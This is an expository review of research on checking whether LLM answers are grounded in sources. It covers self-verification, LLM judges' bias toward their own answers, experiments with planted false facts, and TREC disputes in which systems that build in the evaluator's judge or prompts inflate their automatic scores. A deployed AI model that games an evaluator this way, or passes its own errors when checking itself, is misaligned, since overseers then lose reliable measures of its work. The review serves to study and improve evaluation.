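Having the passage makes the check easier, but the model may misread it the same way twice. Suppose a passage says that a trial enrolled 400 patients, and that 53 of the 212 who completed treatment improved. The model writes that a quarter of the patients in the trial improved, which the passage doesn't support because the quarter refers only to those who completed treatment. The developer then opens a new conversation and gives the model just the claim and the passage. The model divides 53 by 212, gets 25%, and accepts the claim. The new prompt leaves out the draft but still contains the wording that caused the mistake. Asking an open question might prevent the mistake. If the developer asks how many patients enrolled and how many improved, the model will probably reply 400 and 53, which doesn't match a quarter.

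Like a re-run, a second reading catches only the mistakes that happen by chance. If a model misreads one passage in ten at random each time it reads, about 1% of answers still contain the error after the check, but if it misreads the same tenth every time, 10% do.

A model may also pass a claim because it learned the fact in training, even though the passage doesn't contain it. The claim that Harrison was born in Liverpool could easily pass this way. According to *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), models sometimes override the supplied text with what they remember, and an evaluation that checks only whether answers are correct can't detect this. A citation doesn't prove that a statement came from the cited passage, either. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a retrieval-augmented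 model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. *GSAR* (2026) criticizes the usual groundedness scores for giving a claim backed by general knowledge of a field as much credit as one backed by a tool's output.

Neither asking the model how confident it is nor asking it several times will expose this. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) notes that both methods probe the model's own state and never test whether the output depends on the evidence. A more direct test is to edit the evidence. If a developer deletes the relevant sentence from the passage and the model still labels the claim as supported, its verdict did not depend on that sentence.

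Another safeguard is to require a word-for-word quotation, which an ordinary program can look up in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4 supplied a matching quotation for 98.5% of its clinical claims and Claude Opus 5 for 98.3%, counting quotations in the widest window around each claim, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 59.7%. But the program can confirm only that the quotation appears in the source. In the trial example, the model could quote the sentence about the 212 patients exactly and still be wrong about the quarter.

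A model checking its own answer can leave some claims unchecked. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes its own verification questions, so a claim goes untested if the model writes no question about it. In a grounding check, a claim is missed if the model leaves it out when splitting the answer into claims. Part of a claim can also go unchecked. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes verifiers that check the most prominent part of a scientific claim and accept the whole claim, even though another part fails. For example, a verifier might accept "The drug cut deaths by 20% in patients over 65" because the passage mentions the 20%, even if the passage doesn't support the age group.

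Finally, the check covers only what the search returned. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that a judge reading all the retrieved text at once can miss subtle contradictions, while one reading it piece by piece can miss relevant evidence elsewhere. It therefore checks each claim against small pieces first and then against the whole. Neither pass can catch a contradiction with a document that was never retrieved. If a company changed its refund period last month and the search returns only the old policy, an answer that repeats the old policy is grounded but false, and even a perfect grounding verifier would pass it.

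### Experiments with recent models

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested, in a small experiment, whether a fresh conversation still matters for a recent model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. In a fresh session with only the finished piece, it found 27.1% of the planted errors, and 31.5% of its complaints matched a planted error. In the session that had produced the piece, the figures were 28.3% and 26.2%.

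Song combines the two percentages into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. The fresh session scored 28.6 and the original session 27.1, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session, with the first one still in view, scored only 21.7, significantly below the fresh session. When the fresh session also received the original request, it scored 23.8, so the extra context didn't help.

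These numbers call for some caution because Song excluded one run of the original-session condition, after finding that most of its recorded findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would have put the fresh session significantly ahead, as an earlier version of the paper claimed. The scoring also counts reports of real errors as false alarms if Song didn't plant those errors. The reviewer had no source to compare the work with, so the task was closer to proofreading than to checking grounding.

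Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a clearer difference when models rated their own code. A correct patch outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time when the model rated them in a new conversation, and 89% to 92% of the time when it rated them in the same conversation after writing the code. Song's experiment used only 30 pieces of work, so it could have missed a modest effect.

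The old conversation might get in the way for at least two reasons. One is its length. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had models continue reasoning they had almost finished, with and without extra text in the prompt. With a long unrelated input, 46% of the continuations ended the reasoning, compared with 21% without it, and words that often introduce a second thought, such as "wait" and "but", became rarer. The other possible reason is that the error is in the model's own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented errors either as the model's own output or as someone else's, and reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that models corrected when presented as someone else's but not as their own. According to Song, its 14 models were open-source ones without reasoning training. Prompting them with a word that signals a correction removed most of the blind spot, so the models could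 find the errors but mostly didn't look for them without that prompt.

A developer who wants a self-check should therefore run it in a new conversation that contains only the claim and the passage. None of these experiments found that using a new conversation made the check clearly worse, and the shorter prompt costs less. Asking "are you sure?" again in the same conversation is the only arrangement with evidence against it from both 2023 and 2026.

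A fresh conversation doesn't remove the mistakes that come from a model's weights. A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gives a rough idea of their extent by combining pairs of reviews of the same 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, compared with an average of 27.1% for one review, so repeating the check recovers some errors that a single review misses by chance. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%, which suggests that some of the remaining errors were ones Opus 4.6 tends to miss. However, the other company's model may simply have been the better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone.

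All of this concerns code, tutorials and scripts. The closest test of answers with citations uses video and audio instead of text. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about video clips and cite the exact seconds that supported each statement. People labelled 80 of the answers. On one of the two question sets, Gemini 3 Pro was right 86% of the time, but its citations scored only 24.8 out of 100 for how well they supported the facts attached to them. As with Google's AI Overviews, correct answers often came with citations that didn't support them.

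Wan and colleagues then tested whether Gemini models could do the labelling. The models first had to pick out the sentences that contain something to check, a step where a verifier can skip claims. The best combination of model and prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 84.2% on 580 sentences, so even the best judge made a fair number of mistakes before looking at any evidence. The judges also assessed whether the cited seconds supported each fact, and their F1 scores against the human labels ranged from 64 to 73 out of 100. Judging a clip is presumably harder than judging a paragraph, so a text verifier may well do better.

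Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, had also written half of the 80 answers, so some of their verdicts were strictly self-checks, made with the evidence supplied. But each judge's score combines its verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on the others, so the scores don't show whether a judge was more lenient with its own. To find out, an evaluator would have to give several judges the same answers and score each judge separately on the ones it wrote.

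## Three models judging their own and each other's answers

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer the same questions from retrieved text passages, then had each model judge every answer, including its own. They planted a false fact in the passages for each question so that they would know which answers were wrong.

### Planting the false fact

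The questions come from GaRAGe, a public dataset with human-written answers and labels showing which passages answer each question. For each question, a language model chose one claim that the answer depended on, made up a plausible false version, and rewrote every passage that stated or implied the original claim.

One question is how Caitlin Clark's debut in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, affected attendance in 2024. In the original passages, attendance rose 48% from the year before. In the altered version, three passages give the rise as 35%, while other details, such as the total of 2,353,735 fans, stay the same.

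The three models answered from the altered passages, with instructions to use nothing else, cite the passages, and refuse if the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. GPT-5.4 wrote that attendance rose 35%, which matches the altered passages but contradicts the original. The judges then received the question, the answer and the original passages, and had to report any factual error in the answer when checked against those originals. They weren't told about the alteration.

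An alteration can fail, for instance if one passage still contains the old figure. Selvam and Ghosh ran five checks on each alteration: whether the new value was of the right kind, whether it changed the answer, whether all the rewritten passages agreed, whether any trace of the original remained, and whether the original passages contradicted the new claim. Of 300 questions, 275 passed all five checks, and the main results use only those.

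Only about half the answers stated the false value alone. Some gave both the false and the original value, and a few gave only the original, presumably from memory. The rest refused, reported that the passages conflicted, or left out the changed fact. Grok refused about 25% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 5%. A separate run of GPT-5.4, which was shown the alteration, labelled whether each answer had adopted the false value.

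### Comparing judges on the same answer

The table gives the share of answers with the planted error in which each judge reported an error.

| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

GPT-5.4 caught 78.1% of the errors in its own answers and an average of 82.4% in the other models' answers. Grok also did worst on GPT-5.4's answers, so the gap may be due to the errors in them being harder to spot rather than to GPT-5.4's leniency toward its own answers.

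To avoid this problem, Selvam and Ghosh compare the judges on the same answer. Suppose model $w$ wrote answer $a$, and $u$ and $v$ are the other two models. Let $F_j(a)$ be 1 if judge $j$ flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The contrast for that answer is

$$D(a) = F_w(a) - \frac{F_u(a) + F_v(a)}{2}$$

and it is negative when the model that wrote the answer flags it less often than the other two do. Over the answers that adopted the planted claim, the average was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. So the models caught planted errors in their own answers about as often as the other judges did, and an average shortfall of more than about three points is unlikely.

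Opposite biases could cancel out in an average near zero. The contrast for each judge was −3.8 points for GPT-5.4, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, and only Gemini's interval excluded zero. But Gemini caught more errors in everyone's answers, so its positive contrast is not evidence that it is harsher on itself. It beat the other two judges' average by 6.1 points on its own answers and 6.4 points on the other two models' answers. By the same comparison, GPT-5.4 and Grok did only about one point worse on their own answers than on other models' answers. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that any of the three overlooks a planted error because it wrote the answer.

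Whether the answer also gave the correct value made much more difference. The judges caught the error in 84.6% of their verdicts on answers that stated only the false value, but in 66.7% of their verdicts on answers that gave both. Only 45 answers gave both values, so the 95% interval around the 66.7% is wide, from 54.5% to 78.8%. A judge may find the correct figure in the answer, match it to the passage and not look further, much as a verifier can accept a whole claim after checking only its most prominent part.

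Overall, the judges missed the planted error in about one verdict in six, even though the passages they were given contradicted it. The real rate may be a little lower, because a person who reviewed nine of the apparent misses decided that in three of them the answer had not really adopted the false claim.

### Errors that nobody planted

When an answer avoided the planted claim, the model that wrote it flagged it 4.3 points less often than the other two judges did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). If every flag on such an answer is false, the models seem to raise fewer false flags on their own work.

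However, an answer without the planted error can contain other errors, and the judges had to report those too. One question was how recent changes at the SEC, the American financial regulator, had affected companies' lease reporting. GPT-5.4 avoided the planted claim but attributed the effects of an accounting standard to the SEC. Grok flagged this because the passage credited the standard to a different body, the FASB. Under Selvam and Ghosh's labels, this correct flag counts as a false positive.

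Refusals and reports of conflicting evidence account for 176 of the 209 flags of this kind. In one case, a model answering a question about National Dog Month had read some altered passages saying that the event discourages dog adoption, and it reported that the evidence was inconsistent. A judge that sees only the original passages can reasonably flag that answer. The human reviewer examined 25 of the 209 flags and found 22 real errors of another kind, two mistaken labels and one unclear case, with no clear false flags.

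Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the 4.3-point gap comes from the mismatch between the labels and the judges' task and isn't evidence of leniency. The review supports the first claim better than the second. If most of the flags were right, a judge that raised fewer of them probably missed more real errors, and the models raised fewer flags on their own answers.

Across all 300 questions, the pattern is clearest for GPT-5.4, which was the strictest of the three judges on the other models' answers and the most lenient on its own. Among GPT-5.4's answers that avoided the planted claim, GPT-5.4 flagged 9, Grok 15 and Gemini 19. Among Grok's, GPT-5.4 flagged 38, Grok 31 and Gemini 37. Among Gemini's, GPT-5.4 flagged 30, Grok 22 and Gemini 25.

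These numbers are small, and Selvam and Ghosh treat the results for individual models as exploratory. The reviewer also found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate below about 10%, so a gap of 4.3 points is still possible. The reviewed cases were not a representative sample, and only one person judged them.

Even if the gap is real, GPT-5.4 may be applying the same standard when it writes and when it judges, rather than favouring its own text. A model whose standard allows loose summaries will both write them and pass them, and it will encounter them most often in its own answers.

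### Separating bias from quality

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may be better. If GPT-4o prefers its own answers to those of a small Llama model, for example, it may be judging correctly. An influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had models judge news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

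*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using other, "gold" judgments as a stand-in for true quality. It measures bias as the score a judge gives its own answers minus the score they get from the gold judgments. If the gold judgments are sound, a good model no longer looks biased for rating good answers highly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a remaining problem with the clearest evidence of bias, which is a judge voting for its own wrong answer over a right one. A model gets a question wrong because it finds the question hard, so its vote on that question may be close to a guess. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared how often the judge voted for each. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

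On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 65% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 42% to other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 23 points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, and its self-preference was only 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, self-preference was about 90% lower than earlier methods would have reported. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about 20 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. These are older models, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

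Another approach is to compare only answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 general questions, and two further models scored the answers out of 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and its vote counted only if it chose the same answer both times. The baseline was how often it chose a given answer when neither answer in the pair was its own.

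Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three had no clear preference. The average difference from baseline across all 20 is less than two points, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would see almost no bias. The method depends on the two scoring models. People's groupings of answers by quality agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal.

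### Does the bias carry over to checking facts?

All of this concerns which answer a model prefers, whereas a grounding check tests whether a passage supports a claim. Some evidence suggests that the bias weakens when the question is about facts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate human-written passages and the same passages reworded by each model. Both models rated the reworded versions higher for quality, but GPT-3.5 had no significant preference when rating how well a passage answered a question.

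Llama 2 fits the paper's title less well. On one of the two question sets, the gap between its ratings of its own versions and of the human ones grew from 0.24 to 0.56 on a five-point scale when the prompt asked about suitability. Much of this was a preference for machine-written text in general, because it also rated GPT-3.5's versions 0.44 above the human ones. In a second test, where the models answered questions from two passages, they showed no overall preference for their own text. The models weren't asked to check answers in either test, so the two tests support Selvam and Ghosh's result only indirectly.

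*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, used nearly the same comparison as Selvam and Ghosh and got a very different result. Eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. All eight ranked their own answers higher, on average, than the other models ranked them. The average gap was 1.22 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was nearly three.

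The judges in that study ranked answers on overall clinical judgment and had no passages to check them against, while the judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* could look up the correct figure. That probably explains much of the difference. Also, the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether the judges or their rivals ranked the answers better. (The grounding benchmark FACTS Grounding lies somewhere in between, with judges rating their own models' answers 3.23% higher on average.)

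Leaving the models' names out of the prompt doesn't remove the bias. On the same 200 questions, it was 1.24 places when the names were hidden and slightly smaller, 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer. So the judges seem to be responding to something in the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two competing explanations. Judges may recognise their own writing, or they may prefer text whose wording they would have found easy to predict.

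### Leniency and shared misreading

A model may approve its own error because it judges its own text more leniently, or because it misreads the passage in the same way when answering and when judging. *Eval-Pair Matrix* tests only the first explanation. GPT-5.4 read its passages correctly when it wrote that attendance rose 35%, since they gave that figure. It then judged the answer against clean passages that gave 48%, so the cause of the original error was no longer present.

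In a working system, the writer and the verifier read the same passages, so the model checks a claim against the same text that misled it the first time, such as the sentence about the 212 patients in the trial example. A model that isn't lenient toward its own answers could still repeat the same misreading every time. A developer therefore can't use Selvam and Ghosh's near-zero result to estimate how many of its own misreadings a model will miss.

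The experiment is also limited because it used one model from each company and collected one verdict from each judge on each answer. The planted errors contradict the passages outright, unlike the claim that George Harrison was born in Liverpool, which is true but absent from the passage.

Different models can also miss the same error, and then replacing the judge wouldn't help. Selvam and Ghosh don't report how many planted errors all three judges missed, but their counts of each judge's misses give an upper limit. On GPT-5.4's answers, the best judge missed 24 errors, so all three can have at most 24 misses in common. The limits are 23 for Grok's answers and 14 for Gemini's, which makes 61 in total across the 499 answers that adopted the planted claim. If the judges' misses were unrelated, we would expect only about two errors to be missed by all three. The true number could be anywhere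 from 0 to 61, and anyone could count it from the verdicts Selvam and Ghosh released.

To study misreading, an experiment needs errors that the models made themselves. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports such an experiment on tasks other than grounding, using criteria that a program can check. On one benchmark, the criteria were simple instructions, such as using no commas. On the other, models wrote programs, and the criteria were whether each program passed particular tests. Twelve models judged whether the outputs met the criteria. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it marked failed criteria as met, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

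On the programs, GPT-5's ratio was 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. On the simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with an interval that included 1, as did the intervals for most of the other judges. GPT-5's ratio on the programs may be so high partly because its verdicts there were right 97% of the time. It probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by a very small rate gives a large ratio. GPT-5 also wrote better programs than most, so its failures may have been on harder problems. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but it fell to 0 in the easiest.

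Shared misreading would explain better than leniency alone why the ratio was so much higher for programs than for simple instructions. A judge that went easy on its own text could do so in both cases. But a model that overlooks a special case when it writes a program may well overlook it again when it judges the program, whereas an instruction about commas leaves little to misunderstand. This is only an inference, because Pombal and colleagues didn't try to separate the two causes.

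A grounding version of the test would keep the passages intact and let the models make their own mistakes. People would then decide which claims the passages support, and the evaluator would compare the judges on the same claims, as Selvam and Ghosh did. If a model missed more of its own errors than the other judges did, the cause could still be either leniency or misreading. To tell which, the evaluator could have another model reword the claims without changing their meaning. This should reduce the effect of any preference for the model's own style but not the effect of misreading the passage.

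## A relevance judge used as a ranker at TREC 2024

Researchers who study search engines have argued publicly about scoring systems with a judge that the systems also contain, using data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). NIST, the US standards institute, has run TREC for more than thirty years. Research groups run their systems on the same queries and documents, and people trained by NIST judge the results. One task in 2024 was retrieval for RAG. Each submission, called a run, returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. The organisers also had an LLM judge called UMBRELA grade passages, to compare its grades with the human ones. Two other researchers then put UMBRELA inside the competing systems and measured how the scores changed.

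UMBRELA grades relevance (how well a passage helps answer the query), not grounding. A relevant passage may not support a given claim in the answer, so we can't infer anything about grounding verifiers from UMBRELA's error rates. The case matters here because researchers tested the same judge both as a component of the systems and as the means of scoring them.

### The case for the judge

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source copy of a relevance judge that researchers at Microsoft had described. It prompts GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer the query, 2 if the answer is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the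 passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to return a grade without giving reasons.

UMBRELA's labels for individual passages often differed from human labels. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the two on data from five earlier years of TREC, and agreement was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. UMBRELA matched about 75% of the human 0s but only about 30% of the 2s. The human labels weren't always better. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", a person gave the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag, and UMBRELA gave it 0.

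The two sets of labels agreed much better on which systems were best. Upadhyay and colleagues scored each system by nDCG, which adds up the grades of the passages it returned, gives less weight to those further down the list, and divides by the total for the best possible list. They compared the two resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.87 and 0.94, so the rankings disagreed on roughly 3% to 6% of pairs.

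A judge can be wrong about many passages and still rank systems well if its mistakes affect all systems about equally, because those errors then average out over thousands of passages.

In 2024, UMBRELA's developers and colleagues at NIST repeated the comparison on new queries, which GPT-4o couldn't have seen in training. Across 75 systems, tau was 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well a run does overall, and they saw no clear benefit in having people and the model share the work. Using a model was also practical, since people judged only 27 of the queries and a model can grade the rest quickly and cheaply.

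Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accept the correlation but reject the conclusion. Both had co-written *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), in which GPT-3.5 reached a similar correlation, a tau of 0.86, on TREC data from 2021. That paper still warned against giving up human judges, partly because LLMs would end up grading the output of other LLMs.

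They also point out that a few very bad systems can raise tau, since any judge can tell them from the good ones. Without the bottom 15 systems, tau falls from 0.89 to 0.84. UMBRELA did worse at ranking the best systems, which matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. The system UMBRELA ranked first was fifth by human judgment, and the system human judges ranked first was sixth under UMBRELA.

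### Two runs with a judge inside

Clarke's team had submitted one of the 75 runs to exploit automatic scoring. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 ordinary search runs, had GPT-4o grade them with the prompt from the 2023 paper, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. They ranked the passages first by the results of these comparisons and then by grade. The run came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human judges.

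The same team got a different result with a second run, which used another LLM judging prompt to re-order the passages in the organisers' baseline run. The re-ordering moved the baseline from 9th to 4th by human judgment and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA. So an LLM judge can improve a system, and UMBRELA doesn't always overrate a system that contains one. Neither run used UMBRELA's own prompt, so a further experiment was needed to see what happens when the same judge both ranks the passages and scores the system.

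### Re-ranking every system with UMBRELA

Clarke and Dietz sorted the passages in every submitted run by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order for ties. They then scored the sorted runs twice, once with the human labels and once with UMBRELA's.

Sorting consistently improved the systems' scores under the human labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA after sorting, which suggests they had almost no room to improve. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human labels.

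The table gives tau between the human and automatic rankings, counting only the systems that did best by human judgment.

| Systems compared | Original runs | Runs sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 runs, the share of pairs that UMBRELA and the human judges ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. The lower rows are weaker evidence of circularity, because the two already disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs among the top 20 original runs, and sorting made this only slightly worse. That disagreement is still a good reason not to use UMBRELA to choose between two leading systems.

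The −0.40 rests on only ten pairs of systems, seven of which UMBRELA and people ranked in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings of five systems would disagree at least that much about 24% of the time. So UMBRELA showed no sign of agreeing with people about the order of the top five, but there is little evidence that it systematically reverses that order.

With only 27 queries, the human ranking is also uncertain, especially for systems with nearly equal scores. Sorting every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike, so even an unbiased judge would probably agree less with the human ranking afterwards. This may explain some of the fall in tau from 0.84 to 0.63. One could test this by sorting the runs with a different judge that makes different mistakes, then scoring them with UMBRELA again. If tau fell just as far, circularity would not be the main cause. Clarke and Dietz criticise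 the organisers' study for having no error bars but give none for their own figures.

The experiment also reused the labels the organisers had used to score the track, so every sorted system had the evaluator's exact verdicts. Clarke and Dietz answer that any participant could have run UMBRELA, which is public. But a participant's grades would probably have differed from the official ones in some cases, so the experiment is close to a worst case.

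The scoring formula, rather than any of this, explains why twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but about 0.70 with human grades. When a run is sorted by UMBRELA's grades and then scored with those same grades, it loses points only if it failed to retrieve passages that UMBRELA would have graded higher. If only the first ten places count, for example, a system gets a perfect score on a query as long as its 100 passages include ten with the top grade. The score still measures what the system found, so it is slightly more informative than a deterministic re-run of a grounding check, which every released claim passes.

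### Why a good component makes a bad measure

Clarke and Dietz quote Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the study they criticise, as writing that "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A search system and a relevance judge both predict whether a person would find a passage relevant. If the judge predicts better than the system does, adding it to the system will help.

Suppose a search returns 100 passages in random order, and 20 of them are relevant. A judge accepts 16 of the relevant passages and 8 of the 80 irrelevant ones. It accepts 24% of the passages when 20% are relevant, so it measures this unsorted list fairly well.

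Now a developer has the system put the accepted passages first. About 13 of the first 20 passages are relevant, up from 4, so the system is much better. But the judge accepts all 20 and gives them a perfect score.

Suppose a competitor with a better method puts all 20 relevant passages first. The judge accepts only 16 of them, so the competitor scores 80% and loses to a system with 13 relevant passages. The judge makes the same mistakes as before, but they no longer affect all the systems equally. Its 8 wrong acceptances raise the score of the system that used it, while its 4 wrong rejections lower only the competitor's score.

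The same arithmetic applies to a grounding verifier. Clarke and Dietz also argue that only people can provide a gold standard, because relevance means usefulness to a person. That argument applies less well to grounding, because whether a passage supports a claim depends less on what the reader needs. A very accurate model might one day be an acceptable reference for grounding, but it would still have to make different mistakes from the verifier in the system.

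### Whether a validation lasts

If a judge's mistakes fall evenly only on systems that don't contain it, its validation against human judges can go out of date. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) argues that this will happen to any successful judge. Researchers first validate the judge on existing systems, few of which use it. Developers then add it to their systems because it improves them, as human judges confirm. Because the new systems contain the judge, the old correlation no longer shows that the judge can rank them. Companies that still rely on its scores may choose worse systems.

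Dietz doubts that technical safeguards will prevent this. An evaluator can combine several judges or vary the prompts, but a developer can build the same methods into a system. The paper proposes collecting new human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation, one of its four conditions for a valid LLM judge. Dietz also expects a judge to lose its ability to tell the best systems apart as they approach the limits of the judge's knowledge, even if those systems don't contain the judge.

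People on both sides of the dispute have agreed on a middle position. Clarke and Dietz wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) with colleagues including Nick Craswell of Microsoft, who helped to develop UMBRELA. The paper repeats the sorting experiment and describes UMBRELA's scores for the sorted systems as invalid. It still considers LLM judgments acceptable in research, provided that someone has recently validated them against real users' judgments and the developers can show that information from the judge didn't leak into the system.

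The organisers came closest to replying in their evaluation of the following year's runs. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) replaced the single judge with an ensemble of five models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. According to NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025), an ensemble the organisers submitted took a majority vote over variants of UMBRELA. People judged 22 of the 105 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues call the automatic method a "reliable run-level surrogate for manual evaluation", much the same conclusion as before.

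Their published scores support it better than the 2024 scores did. Among the 20 runs with the highest human scores, tau is about 0.81, up from 0.51 the year before. The same two runs top both rankings, and the best one scored 0.69 from human judges and 0.68 from the ensemble, so there is no sign of inflation. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the queries and the grading scale had changed.

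Many of the 2025 systems used LLMs to rank passages, so using LLMs inside systems doesn't by itself make the measure unreliable. One of the organisers' runs used a re-ranker based on Qwen3, a relative of one of the five judges, and came seventh in both rankings. But unlike the systems in Clarke and Dietz's experiment, which had UMBRELA's grades to sort by, the 2025 systems probably didn't have the ensemble's grades. The good result therefore doesn't test Dietz's prediction, which is about systems that contain the judge.

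The same overview reports that GPT-OSS 120B graded whether cited passages supported the sentences in the answers, and its ranking of systems was close to the human one. TREC also invited groups to submit their own relevance judges, and the best of them agreed with the human labels at only 0.30 to 0.34. A judge that is often wrong about single passages may still be good enough to compare systems' average scores, but a production check has to judge each claim separately, so errors don't average out.

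By 2026, at least one TREC participant had adopted the judge much as Clarke and Dietz predicted. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two small models grade documents with the UMBRELA prompt. The models' grades have about half the weight in the first ranking, and the system submits a document only if at least one model grades it 2 or more on what was by then a 0 to 4 scale. The official evaluation also counted a document as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was 2 or more.

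Even so, only 45.5% of the submitted documents counted as relevant. The most likely reason is that a different model ran the prompt for the official scores, and models apply it very differently. In the team's development data, one of its two models graded 76% of the documents 2 or higher, while GPT-5.5 graded 49% that high. A system that shares only the evaluator's prompt may therefore gain much less than one that has the evaluator's labels.

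The team's development scores were more circular than the official ones. Irankhah and colleagues chose their ranking weights by testing them against labels from three models, two of which were already part of the system. Before the last re-ranking step, the top ten results scored 0.71 and 0.64 on those two models' labels and 0.57 on GPT-5.5's. After GPT-5.6 Sol re-ordered the top 30 documents, the scores were 0.72, 0.62 and 0.63. The only large gain was on the labels from GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company as the re-ranker. The new order may really have been better, but that can't be confirmed with labels from models alone.

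## A citation filter built from the evaluator's own prompts

UMBRELA grades relevance, so the TREC 2024 experiment gave only indirect evidence of what happens when a system contains the grounding check that later scores it. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) have since tested that case in *Insider Knowledge*. They built a report-writing system called Crucible and had it discard every sentence that failed the citation check in AutoARGUE, the program that would score the reports. They worked closely with AutoARGUE's developers, but the program is open-source, so anyone could have built the same filter.

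### How AutoARGUE scores a report

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) introduced ARGUE, a method for evaluating long reports with citations, and AutoARGUE automates it. Before any scoring, people read documents on the topic and write questions that a good report should answer, with acceptable answers for each. Each question with its answers is a *nugget*. For a report on the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one of the questions is what the lawsuits allege.

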